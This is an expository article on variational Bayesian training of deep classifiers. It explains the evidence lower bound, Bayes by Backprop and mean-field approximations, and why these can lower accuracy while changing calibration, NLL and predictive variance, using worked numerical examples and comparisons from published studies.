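# Variational Bayesian training of deep classifiers: why accuracy can fall while uncertainty estimates improve

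## How a distribution over weights is trained and how its predictions are scored

Variational Bayesian training fits a neural network in which every weight, or adjustable number, has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The Bayesian aim is to keep all the weight settings that the data leave plausible and average their predictions in proportion to how plausible each setting is. This average cannot be computed exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers use variational inference, which approximates the exact distribution with the closest member of a simpler family, found by optimisation. They mainly hope to get confidence estimates they can trust. For example, a network's diagnoses are more useful to a doctor if the ones marked "90% certain" are right about nine times in ten.

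Variational training averages predictions over many plausible networks, which is meant to improve on picking one. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared it with several alternatives on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The variational network had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits. The researchers then rotated the digits or slid them sideways by increasing amounts, so that they looked less and less like the training data. Under heavy distortion, the variational network gave the best probabilities by a wide margin and was much less often wrong with high confidence.

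"Better uncertainty" can mean several things, and a model can improve in one sense but not another. Whether the fall in accuracy reflects a real trade-off therefore depends partly on what the training optimises and partly on what the scores measure.

### From one network to many

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and gives a probability to each of K classes. Its last layer produces K real numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

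p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights, w, that makes the correct labels in the training data D as probable as possible. At each step, backpropagation uses the chain rule to efficiently compute the derivative of the objective with respect to every weight, and the optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the objective.

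The Bayesian version starts from a prior P(w), a distribution over weights assumed before any data arrive, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule then combines it with the likelihood P(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w gives to the observed labels:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior. To classify a new input, one averages the class probabilities of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability. In practice, one samples a few weight settings and averages their outputs. If three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the averaged prediction is 0.75. Averaging lowers confidence where the sampled networks disagree and changes almost nothing where they agree. All the hoped-for improvement in uncertainty estimates comes from this averaging.

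There is no practical way to compute the denominator, P(D), because it is the likelihood averaged over every possible setting of the weights, an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights.

### The variational objective

Variational inference gets around P(D) by never needing its value. Choose a family of distributions q(w | θ) that is easy to sample from, with adjustable parameters θ, and look for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Writing E_q for an average over weights drawn from q:

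KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q( log q(w | θ) − log P(w | D) )

Bayes' rule in logarithms says that log P(w | D) = log P(D | w) + log P(w) − log P(D). Substituting this, and noticing that E_q( log q(w | θ) − log P(w) ) is itself a KL divergence, this time from q to the prior, gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = log P(D) − { E_q( log P(D | w) ) − KL(q ‖ prior) }

The unknown log P(D) does not depend on θ, so minimizing the left side means maximizing the expression in braces, which contains nothing intractable. This expression is the variational objective. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the objective can never exceed log P(D), which statisticians call the evidence. The objective is therefore also called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

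The first term is the expected log-likelihood: how well the network fits the training labels, averaged over the randomness in its own weights. The second, the KL penalty, is the price of moving away from the prior. For a single Gaussian weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ, under a prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, the penalty is

log(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − 1/2

This penalty is zero when the weight's distribution equals the prior. It grows as the mean moves away from zero and as the distribution narrows. With s = 1 and μ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.44 for σ = 0.5 and 2.62 for σ = 0.05. The penalties are summed over all weights, so the total grows with the size of the network, whereas the likelihood term grows with the number of training examples.

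The same objective first reached neural networks through data compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who transmits the training labels to a receiver by sending a network and then its errors, using as few bits as possible. They gave each weight Gaussian noise with its own mean and variance. A noisy weight takes few bits to send. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value, and the receiver can later recover those bits. Subtracting them leaves a net message length exactly equal to the KL divergence between the weight's distribution and the prior. However, noisy weights make noisier predictions, so the errors take more bits to send. Hinton and van Camp could compute exact derivatives only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, which excluded today's deep classifiers.

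Eighteen years later, Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* dropped the requirement for exact computation. It sampled weights from q and averaged the resulting gradients, which works for nearly any differentiable network. The exact gradient for the variance involves second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation, so Graves replaced them with squared first derivatives. This is exact only if the network already models the data perfectly. On the TIMIT speech corpus, a recurrent network with learned weight noise had a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, against 27.1% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The comparison slightly favours the noisy network, which needed no validation set and so trained on about 5% more speech. Even so, variational training improved accuracy in this early result, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the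 objective itself lowers accuracy.

### One step of Bayes by Backprop

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, the algorithm behind most later work. Benchmark papers usually call it SVI, for stochastic variational inference. Each weight has two learned numbers, a mean μ and a parameter ρ that sets the standard deviation through σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which is positive for any ρ.

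1. Draw a noise value ε for each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Set w = μ + log(1 + exp(ρ)) × ε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute f = log P(D | w) + log P(w) − log q(w | θ), a one-sample estimate of the variational objective.
4. Backpropagate to get ∂f/∂w, as in ordinary training.
5. Compute the two gradients: Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ, and Δρ = (∂f/∂w) × ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
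6. Update μ to μ + αΔμ and ρ to ρ + αΔρ, where α is the learning rate.

The factor ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) is the derivative of w with respect to ρ. Both updates use the same backpropagated gradient, so a step needs no second backward pass. Even so, Blundell and colleagues found that each iteration took about twice as long as one with dropout, a common technique that randomly disables units during training.

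Let g be the derivative of log P(D | w) + log P(w) at the sampled weight. For a Gaussian q, the remaining terms cancel in the mean's gradient, so Δμ = g, the ordinary gradient evaluated at a randomly perturbed weight. The gradient for the standard deviation is gε + 1/σ. The 1/σ term always widens the distribution, while gε narrows it when g and ε have opposite signs. Suppose μ = 0.5, σ = 0.05 and ε = 1.2, so that w = 0.56. If the fit worsens sharply in that direction, with g = −30, the gradient for σ is −36 + 20 = −16 and the distribution narrows. If the network hardly depends on this weight and g = −5, the gradient is −6 + 20 = 14 and the distribution widens. Over many draws, σ settles where the two terms balance, so weights end up with less noise the more the fit depends on them.

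The reparameterisation trick in step 2 makes the gradient unbiased. The objective is an average over weights w drawn from q, and q changes with θ. Sampling w and then differentiating with w held fixed would miss that dependence. Writing w as a fixed function of θ and ε puts all the dependence on θ inside the function, because the distribution of the noise ε does not depend on θ. The derivative of the average then equals the average of the derivatives. The gradient from a single noise draw may point in a poor direction, but the mean over all possible draws is the exact gradient of the objective, so Graves's squared-derivative substitute is not needed.

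Unbiased here means unbiased for the variational objective, which does not guarantee a good approximation to the posterior. If no distribution in the chosen family resembles the posterior, even a perfect optimiser will find a bad approximation.

An unbiased gradient estimate can still be noisy. In the basic implementation, every example in a minibatch (the small batch of data used for one update) shares a single draw of the weights, so the noise does not average out across the batch. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes Flipout, a 2018 method that multiplies the shared weight noise by random signs that differ for each example. This removes the correlation between examples and leaves each weight's distribution unchanged. Valdenegro-Toro also warns that Bayes by Backprop can need several times more passes through the data than ordinary training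 and tends not to converge on large models, though natural-gradient optimisers have since eased that problem.

The KL penalty applies once to the whole dataset, so when each pass is divided into M minibatches, each update should include only 1/M of the penalty. Blundell and colleagues also tried weighting the penalty heavily for the first few minibatches of each pass and lightly afterwards, and found that this worked well. They replaced the usual Gaussian prior with a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and their MNIST error rates with this prior were comparable to those of dropout.

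There are two ways to predict with a trained distribution over weights. The first is to sample several weight settings and average their predicted probabilities, as the Bayesian argument requires. The second is to set every weight to its mean and run a single network, the variational mean, which takes no more computation than an ordinary network. Graves recommended the second as a shortcut that worked well in practice. The two methods can differ in both accuracy and confidence, so a benchmark's results can depend on which one it uses.

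### What the mean-field restriction leaves out

Bayes by Backprop as described gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others. This mean-field restriction keeps the number of parameters manageable. Blundell and colleagues' largest MNIST network had 2.4 million weights, so independent Gaussians need 4.8 million parameters, while a Gaussian with a correlation for every pair of weights would need close to three trillion.

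The correlations that an independent Gaussian discards can be strong. Suppose the data constrain the sum of two weights tightly but their difference only loosely, so that in the posterior each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is −0.95. The independent Gaussian q that minimises the KL divergence to this posterior gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.31, because the divergence is very large wherever q puts probability on settings that the posterior all but rules out. In the true posterior, the sum has a variance of 0.1 and the difference a variance of 3.9. The approximation gives both a variance of 0.195, which is almost twice the true value for the sum and a twentieth of the true value for the difference.

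A single Gaussian also has only one peak. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output, so every good solution has many copies elsewhere in weight space. The Gaussian can miss these copies without harm, since they all make the same predictions. Missing solutions that fit the training data equally well but predict differently on new inputs matters more, because predictive averaging relies on their disagreement.

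*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several ordinary networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and averaging their class probabilities. Each network trains on the full dataset in its own random order. Giving each network a random resample of the data, the traditional way to make ensemble members differ, made results worse; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The method uses no prior or KL penalty, and includes an optional step of training on slightly perturbed inputs. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) describes both mean-field training and deep ensembles as distributions over weights. Mean-field training gives a smooth distribution around one solution,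 while a deep ensemble gives equal probability to a few isolated solutions that may lie far apart. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one.

### Accuracy, calibration and proper scores

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the predicted class is the true one. It does not depend on confidence, so a correct prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%.

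Calibration is about confidence alone. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all its predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting n test predictions into M bins by confidence and averaging the gap in each bin:

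ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.72, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038, or 3.8%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network, almost all of it overconfidence.

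Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that without assumptions about the data, no procedure can estimate the true expected calibration error (ECE) with guaranteed accuracy, and the binned version is only a proxy. Ashukha and colleagues add that the bias of the binned estimate may differ from one model to the next, which is a problem because ECE is mainly used to compare models. A difference of half a percentage point between two methods may therefore mean very little.

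Two other scores measure the overall quality of the predicted probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p(true class) over the test set. An example contributes 0.105 to this average if the true class has a predicted probability of 0.9, 0.693 if it has 0.5, and 4.61 if it has 0.01. The penalty has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is the squared difference between each predicted probability and its target (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), averaged over the classes. It penalizes confident mistakes less heavily because each squared difference cannot exceed 1. Some papers sum over the classes instead, which multiplies the score by the number of classes.

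NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not strictly proper. Take a test set with ten classes of equal size and a classifier that ignores its input and always assigns 10% to each class. Its confidence is always 10%, and its accuracy is also 10% whichever class is counted as its prediction, so its ECE is exactly zero. Its NLL is 2.30, the value for pure guessing among ten classes, which shows that the forecast is uninformative. Ovadia and colleagues note that predicting the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and they report ECE anyway because it is popular and intuitive. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly argues that a low ECE proves little, but a very high one does indicate a problem with the uncertainty estimates. This matters for a method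 suspected of losing accuracy, because a network can lower its ECE simply by making vaguer predictions.

### Repairing confidence after training

Overconfidence is often easy to fix. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular, divides all the logits of a trained network by one number T before the softmax. A T above 1 draws the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them further apart. One chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. On the CIFAR-100 network above, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

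Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change their order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved a converse in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. Temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes a predicted class. They also showed that log-probabilities work as well as logits, so the correction can be applied to the averaged output of a variational network or an ensemble, which has no single set of logits to divide.

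In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical explanation of why this fix can matter so much in comparisons. Any proper score splits into two parts. Refinement error is what would remain if the network's outputs were mapped to the best possible new probabilities, and it reflects how well the network separates the classes. Calibration error is the rest, which post-processing can in principle remove. (ECE is a different quantity and is not a component of any proper score.) The two parts can reach their minima at different points in training. Guo and colleagues had already seen test error on CIFAR-100 fall from 29% to 27% while NLL got worse. Ordinary training was improving accuracy while making the probabilities worse, roughly the reverse of what Ovadia and colleagues found for variational training on MNIST. Berta and colleagues note that large models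 are often well calibrated after a single pass over their pre-training data, but that calibration error tends to return with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts them to a particular task.

In a hypothetical two-class problem, network A always predicts with 99% confidence and is right 95% of the time, whichever class it predicts. Network B always predicts with 92% confidence and is right 92% of the time. Temperature scaling with T = 1.56 lowers A's confidence to 95%.

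| Network | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 99% | 4% | 0.240 | 0.049 |
| B | 92% | 92% | 0% | 0.279 | 0.074 |
| A, rescaled | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0.199 | 0.048 |

B has a better ECE than the original A but does worse on both proper scores, because its three extra mistakes per hundred predictions worsen those scores more than A's overconfidence does. A's NLL of 0.240 consists of 0.199 of refinement error and 0.041 of calibration error, and rescaling removes the calibration error without changing accuracy. B's NLL of 0.279 is all refinement error, so adjusting its confidence can't lower it.

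Raw NLL can also mislead. If A's confidence were 99.9% instead of 99%, its NLL would be 0.346, and B would have the better NLL too. Rescaling would bring A back to 0.199. Ashukha and colleagues therefore argue for comparing log-likelihoods only after tuning each method's temperature. When they did so for several image classifiers, most of the advantage of variational networks over ordinary ones disappeared.

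The example may favour A more than a real comparison would. Real networks vary their confidence from one input to the next, and a variational network might be better at giving low confidence to the answers most likely to be wrong. That would lower its refinement error. Temperature scaling could not reproduce this effect, because it divides all logits by the same number and so gives a hard image and an easy one the same confidence if their logits match. Temperature scaling also relies on validation data that resemble the inputs met in use. On the distorted MNIST digits, where the validation data did not, Ovadia and colleagues found that it had a worse Brier score than every other method except the uncorrected network.

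## Theory: why confidence falls on familiar inputs

The usual warning about variational inference is that it makes models overconfident. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, a standard review for statisticians, state that the method generally underestimates the variance of the posterior because of its objective. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved that for Gaussian posteriors the mean-field approximation never overstates the variance of any single weight. These results suggest that a variational classifier's confidence, if wrong, should be too high.

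That expectation conflates the variance of the weights with the variance of the predictions. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in linear regression, mean-field inference underestimates the variance of the weights but overestimates, on average, the variance of the predictions on inputs like the training data. The earlier example of two correlated weights showed this on a small scale, with mean-field inference giving each weight too little variance and their sum too much.

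### Narrow weights, wide predictions

In Bayesian linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise. With a Gaussian prior, the exact posterior is also Gaussian and has a known formula, so one can compare the mean-field approximation with it directly. The two have the same mean, so they make the same average prediction for every input. They differ only in predictive variance, which is how much the weighted sum varies across plausible weight settings, excluding label noise.

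Any Gaussian posterior has principal directions, perpendicular directions in weight space along which it varies independently. Let δ_q be the exact variance along direction q. Odgers and colleagues showed that the mean-field variance d_p of weight p satisfies

1/d_p = Σ_q c_pq / δ_q

where c_pq is the squared cosine of the angle between direction q and the axis of weight p. For any one weight these coefficients sum to 1, so d_p is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances. The true variance of the same weight is the arithmetic mean with the same coefficients. A harmonic mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, which recovers the textbook result. But it also never falls below the smallest number that goes into it. In the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest, the mean-field approximation must therefore be at least as wide.

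If the prior gives every weight the same variance, the posterior is narrowest in the direction along which the training inputs vary most, because the data are most informative there. New inputs from the same source will also vary most in that direction, so it matters a lot for prediction.

In an example with two weights, the prior precision (one over the variance) is 1 in every direction. Every training input is a multiple of (1, 1), and together the inputs add 99 to the precision along that direction and nothing across it. The exact posterior then has a precision of 100 along (1, 1) and 1 across it, so its variances are 0.01 and 1. Mean-field sets each weight's variance to one over its diagonal entry in the precision matrix. That entry is 1 + 99/2 = 50.5 for both weights, so each variance is 0.0198. Because the mean-field weights are independent and have equal variances, the variance is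 also 0.0198 both along (1, 1) and across it.

When the same information is spread over 1,000 weights, the data still add a precision of 99 along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), but each weight's share is only 0.099. The mean-field variance of each weight is therefore 1/1.099, or about 0.91, close to the prior variance of 1.

| Variance | Exact, 2 weights | Mean-field, 2 weights | Exact, 1,000 weights | Mean-field, 1,000 weights |
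|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of each weight | 0.505 | 0.0198 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Of predictions along the informed direction | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Of predictions across it | 1 | 0.0198 | 1 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 weights, the mean-field approximation understates the variance of each weight only slightly, but it overstates the variance of predictions for familiar inputs of length 1 by a factor of 91.

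The errors in different directions balance so that the ratio of mean-field to exact predictive variance, averaged over the principal directions of the posterior, is always 1. With two weights, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.0198. With 1,000 weights, one ratio is 91 and the other 999 are 0.91. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this, but the proof is short. Each mean-field variance is the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of the exact precision matrix, so the products of these pairs, summed over P weights, equal P. The same sum computed along the principal directions is the sum of the ratios, so their average is 1. A slight understatement of the variance in very many directions therefore has to come with a large overstatement in a few.

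Their main theorem concerns the average over the training inputs themselves. Let N be the number of training examples, η² the noise variance and a the prior precision. For both the exact posterior and its mean-field approximation,

average predictive variance = (η²/N) × (P − a × total variance of the weights)

The total enters with a minus sign and is smaller for mean-field, so mean-field has a larger average predictive variance than the exact posterior on inputs distributed like the training data. In the two-weight example, the bracketed term is 2 − 1.01 = 0.99 for the exact posterior and 2 − 0.04 = 1.96 for mean-field. The shrinkage that textbooks warn about therefore increases predictive variance on these inputs. If test inputs came equally from all directions, mean-field would have the smaller average variance and be overconfident, as textbooks say.

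Choosing the independent Gaussians by some other rule does not remove the problem. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul proved in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) that no factorised approximation to a correlated posterior can match all the usual measures of spread at once. Correcting the variance of each weight would make predictions on familiar inputs much worse. If the two weights above each had their true variance of 0.505, the predictive variance along (1, 1) would also be 0.505, which is 50 times the exact value.

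### From a wider logit to a less confident label

A binary classifier converts a logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and predicts the first class when z is positive. The following example is not part of the theorem. Suppose z is a weighted sum of inputs, the weights have the 1,000-dimensional posterior from the table, and an input of length 3 along the informed direction has a mean logit of 3. Predictive variance is proportional to the square of the input's length, so the logit's variance is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 under the exact posterior and 9 × 0.91 = 8.19 under mean-field.

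The average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no closed formula. The probit approximation gets round this by swapping the sigmoid for a rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution function, a very similar S-shaped curve whose average is easy to compute. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, one picks the scale so that the two curves have the same slope at zero, where the predicted class changes. For a logit with mean m and variance v, the formula that Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use is

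averaged probability ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

With m = 3, the probability of the first class is about 0.95 when the variance is 0.09 and about 0.81 when it is 8.19. The classifier predicts the first class in both cases.

In a two-class problem, averaging predictions over a logit distribution that is symmetric around its mean m changes confidence but not the predicted label, so accuracy stays the same. Each possible logit m + e has a mirror image m − e. The sigmoids of these two logits average more than one half exactly when the logits sum to more than zero. Since the sum is always 2m, every pair's average falls on the same side of one half as the sigmoid of m, and so does the overall average. This argument requires only symmetry around the mean, not the probit approximation or a Gaussian distribution.

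The square root in the formula works like the T of temperature scaling, except that it can differ between inputs. Ideally it would be small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. The exact posterior behaves this way, with a factor of 1.02 for the familiar input above and 2.13 for an input of the same length in an uninformed direction. Mean-field gives 2.05 for both, which is about right for the unfamiliar input but far too large for the familiar one.

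Spread in the weights does help far from the training data. In an ordinary network of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up, because the logit keeps growing. With Gaussian weights, the logit's standard deviation grows in proportion, and Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence then levels off below 100%. In the illustration, the mean-field confidence rises only to about 84% as the input is scaled up without limit. However, Kristiadi and colleagues warn that choosing a prior variance only to reduce confidence far from the training data would also make predictions near it underconfident.

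With several classes, averaging probabilities over sampled networks can change the predicted label. Suppose there are ten classes, and in every sampled network class A has a logit of 2 and eight others have a logit of 0. Class B's logit is 3.8 in half of the networks and −0.2 in the rest, for a mean of 1.8. A single network with the mean logits predicts A, with a probability of 0.34 against 0.28 for B. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.29 for A and 0.40 for B, so the prediction switches to B. This happens because the softmax exponentiates the logits, so B's probability rises more when its logit is high than it falls when its logit is low. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, derive an approximation in which averaging amounts to adding half of each logit's variance to its mean. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves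 the probabilities unchanged, so the ranking changes only when the variances differ. The approximation is rough, and for two classes it can predict a change of label that cannot happen. Without the eight other classes in this example, B's average probability would be 0.48 and A would stay ahead.

Whether a changed label is more often right or wrong depends on whether the variances carry information about the classes. Lowering confidence without changing labels leaves accuracy the same, and its effect on calibration and NLL is easier to work out. If a binary network has 95% confidence on a group of inputs but is right on only 81% of them, lowering its confidence to 81% removes a 14-point calibration gap and improves the NLL from 0.611 to 0.486. If it is right on 95% of them, the same change creates a 14-point gap and worsens the NLL from 0.199 to 0.283.

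In linear regression with a fixed prior and noise level, the mean-field variance depends on the training inputs but not the labels, so it doesn't adjust to how overconfident the model was to begin with. Whether excess variance improves calibration is therefore partly luck. It would help a network like the 110-layer one that Guo and colleagues tested, whose confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 16 points, but it would harm one that was already well calibrated.

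### Temperature and the number of weights

One can try to remove the excess variance by using a cold posterior, which sharpens the exact posterior by raising both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, not on the logits of a trained network. Odgers and colleagues showed that in their linear setting, cooling the posterior leaves the mean of its mean-field approximation unchanged and multiplies every variance by T. In the worked example, predictions on familiar inputs match the exact posterior at T = 0.505 with two weights and at T = 0.011 with 1,000. Predictions across the informed direction need T = 50.5 and T = 1.1, so no single temperature is right for all inputs. Odgers and colleagues prefer the cold posterior here because a tempered posterior, which reweights only the likelihood, would also move the mean.

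Their experiments follow this pattern. They generated training inputs along a single diagonal direction in 2 and in 1,024 dimensions and averaged the test NLL over 10,000 repetitions. In 2 dimensions, mean-field predictions were close to exact and cooling helped a little. In 1,024 dimensions, the mean-field prediction was almost indistinguishable from the prior's and scored far worse than using only the single most probable weight setting. The best temperature was much lower, and cooling too much did less damage than cooling too little. For test inputs perpendicular to the training data, the best temperature was above 1 in 2 dimensions and about 1 in 1,024.

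Odgers and colleagues also proved that in this set-up the mean-field predictive variance approaches the prior's as the number of weights grows. The proof assumes that the total precision from the data stays fixed as weights are added. If that precision grew in proportion to the number of weights, each weight would keep its share and mean-field would still learn something, but the gap between it and the exact posterior would keep widening.

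The researchers then tried real regression problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of small datasets. They passed the inputs through 500 fixed bump-shaped functions, which keeps the model linear in its weights and the exact posterior computable. They held out two test sets, one drawn at random and one taken from the far end of a chosen input variable, and looked for the temperature that brought mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones. The best temperature was below 1 on the training inputs and the random test set, for every dataset and every measure of distance they tried. On the shifted test set it was always higher and often above 1. This is good evidence that the theorem applies to ordinary data as well as contrived data, but the experiment measured closeness to the exact posterior, not accuracy or calibration against the true labels.

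There is much less evidence from neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks, each with two layers, on one-dimensional sinusoidal data using IVON, an optimiser that learns a mean and a variance for each weight. One network was 16 units wide and the other 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the wider network had substantially wider error bars over the region where it had seen data. The experiment had no exact posterior for comparison, so it cannot show whether this extra uncertainty was excessive. The result agrees with separate theoretical work in which the predictions of certain mean-field networks revert to the prior as width increases.

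### The dispute over gaps between clusters

The same theory predicts overconfidence in directions that the data do not cover, a problem researchers had already found. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on two separated clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. A good model's error bars should be narrow at each cluster and wide in the gap. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that can come close to the exact posterior, produced this pattern, but the mean-field error bars were about as narrow in the gap as at the data.

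Correlations between weights explain the difference. For the fitted curve to vary in the gap and still pass through the clusters on either side, a change in one weight has to be offset by changes in others. Weights that vary independently cannot do this, so any variation in the gap also worsens the fit at the clusters.

The same researchers re-split several UCI datasets by sorting the data points by one input and holding out the middle third as the test set, which left a gap in the training data. Mean-field inference had been among the best methods on random splits, but on two of the datasets with a gap, energy and naval, it failed about as catastrophically as an ordinary network with no weight uncertainty.

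Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a theorem based on this observation for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights. It applies to a point r on the line segment between points p and q if the segment passes through the origin, or crosses a coordinate plane at a right angle, and r is closer to the origin or that plane than both p and q are. The variance of the output at r is then at most the sum of the variances at p and q, so a network that is nearly certain at both p and q must also be nearly certain at r.

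Part of the proof considers the network with the first layer's weights held fixed. The output variance is then a sum of squared activations, each multiplied by the variance of one outgoing weight, plus a constant. Each squared activation is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the input, so their sum cannot be high between two points where it is low. Correlations between the outgoing weights would add negative terms and make such a rise possible. The theorem depends only on the weights being independent, so a better prior or optimiser cannot avoid this limit.

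A second hidden layer removes the restriction. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that a mean-field network with two hidden layers and enough units can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions simultaneously, to any accuracy. They doubted that training would find such solutions, and tested this on two clusters of data with networks of one to ten hidden layers. They compared the results with a Gaussian process, which gives the exact answer for infinitely wide networks and agreed closely with HMC where they could run both. At every depth, the mean-field standard deviation was often about ten times too small in the gap between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. A later theorem by Odgers and colleagues would lead us to expect the excess at the clusters.

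In a further test, training started from weight distributions that already had the right shape of uncertainty, and maximising the variational objective destroyed that shape. This suggests that the problem comes at least partly from the objective itself, and not just from the difficulty of optimising it.

They also tested each model on the naval dataset by always labelling next the point with the highest predictive variance. With one hidden layer, this reduced the Gaussian process's test error from 0.12 with random choices to 0.04. The mean-field network's error rose from 0.15 to 0.94, because the selected points were on the outside of the data and whole clusters in the middle were left out. With four hidden layers, the mean-field network did no better with this method than with random choices (0.31 against 0.32 for random).

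Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, were more hopeful, arguing that depth can substitute for correlations between weights. In a network without nonlinear units, the layers' weight matrices multiply into one matrix. Different entries of that matrix contain some of the same weights, so they are correlated even when the weights themselves are independent. Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers of weights are enough to allow a correlation between any two entries, and they extended this result locally to some nonlinear networks. They also proved that for regression, two hidden layers can reproduce essentially the whole predictive distribution, not only its mean and variance. They acknowledged that this may take an enormous number of units, and that such a solution may score poorly on the variational objective, so training may never find it.

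They drew HMC samples to see what real posteriors look like, using networks with about 1,000 weights and one to ten hidden layers on a two-class toy problem. They then fitted two Gaussians to a single peak of the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deep ones. The test somewhat favoured mean-field, since every chain started from a mean-field solution. HMC also sampled the deepest networks poorly. With ReLU units, accuracy fell from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 74.6% with ten.

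Their comparison of published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is mixed. Accuracy was as good or slightly better without correlations between weights, but the effect on calibration depended on the method. A mean-field variational optimiser had an ECE of 2.9%, against 8.0% for a variational method with correlations. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during ordinary training, had an ECE on the largest network of 2.8% with a simplified set of correlations and 5.7% with none. Farquhar and colleagues call that difference marginal, which seems to understate it.

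They also question how widely the single-layer theorem applies. It bounds the variance of each logit but not how often the predicted class changes. The bound also weakens quickly with more input dimensions. Away from the special lines, it is the sum of the variances at all the corners of a box, and ten inputs give 1,024 corners, so it rules out very little. The experiments behind the pessimistic view were also small. Those that Farquhar and colleagues examined used at most a few dozen training points and 50 units per layer.

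Much of the disagreement comes from the groups measuring different things. Foong, Burt and colleagues compared predictions with those of a near-exact posterior under the same prior. Farquhar and colleagues compared distributions over weights and looked at benchmark scores. For small regression problems, comparing predictions is more convincing, because Odgers and colleagues have since shown that errors in weights and errors in predictions can have opposite signs. Farquhar and colleagues did give an example of a three-layer network with more uncertainty in the gap, but it was still less uncertain there than HMC, and they had tuned its temperature to get that result.

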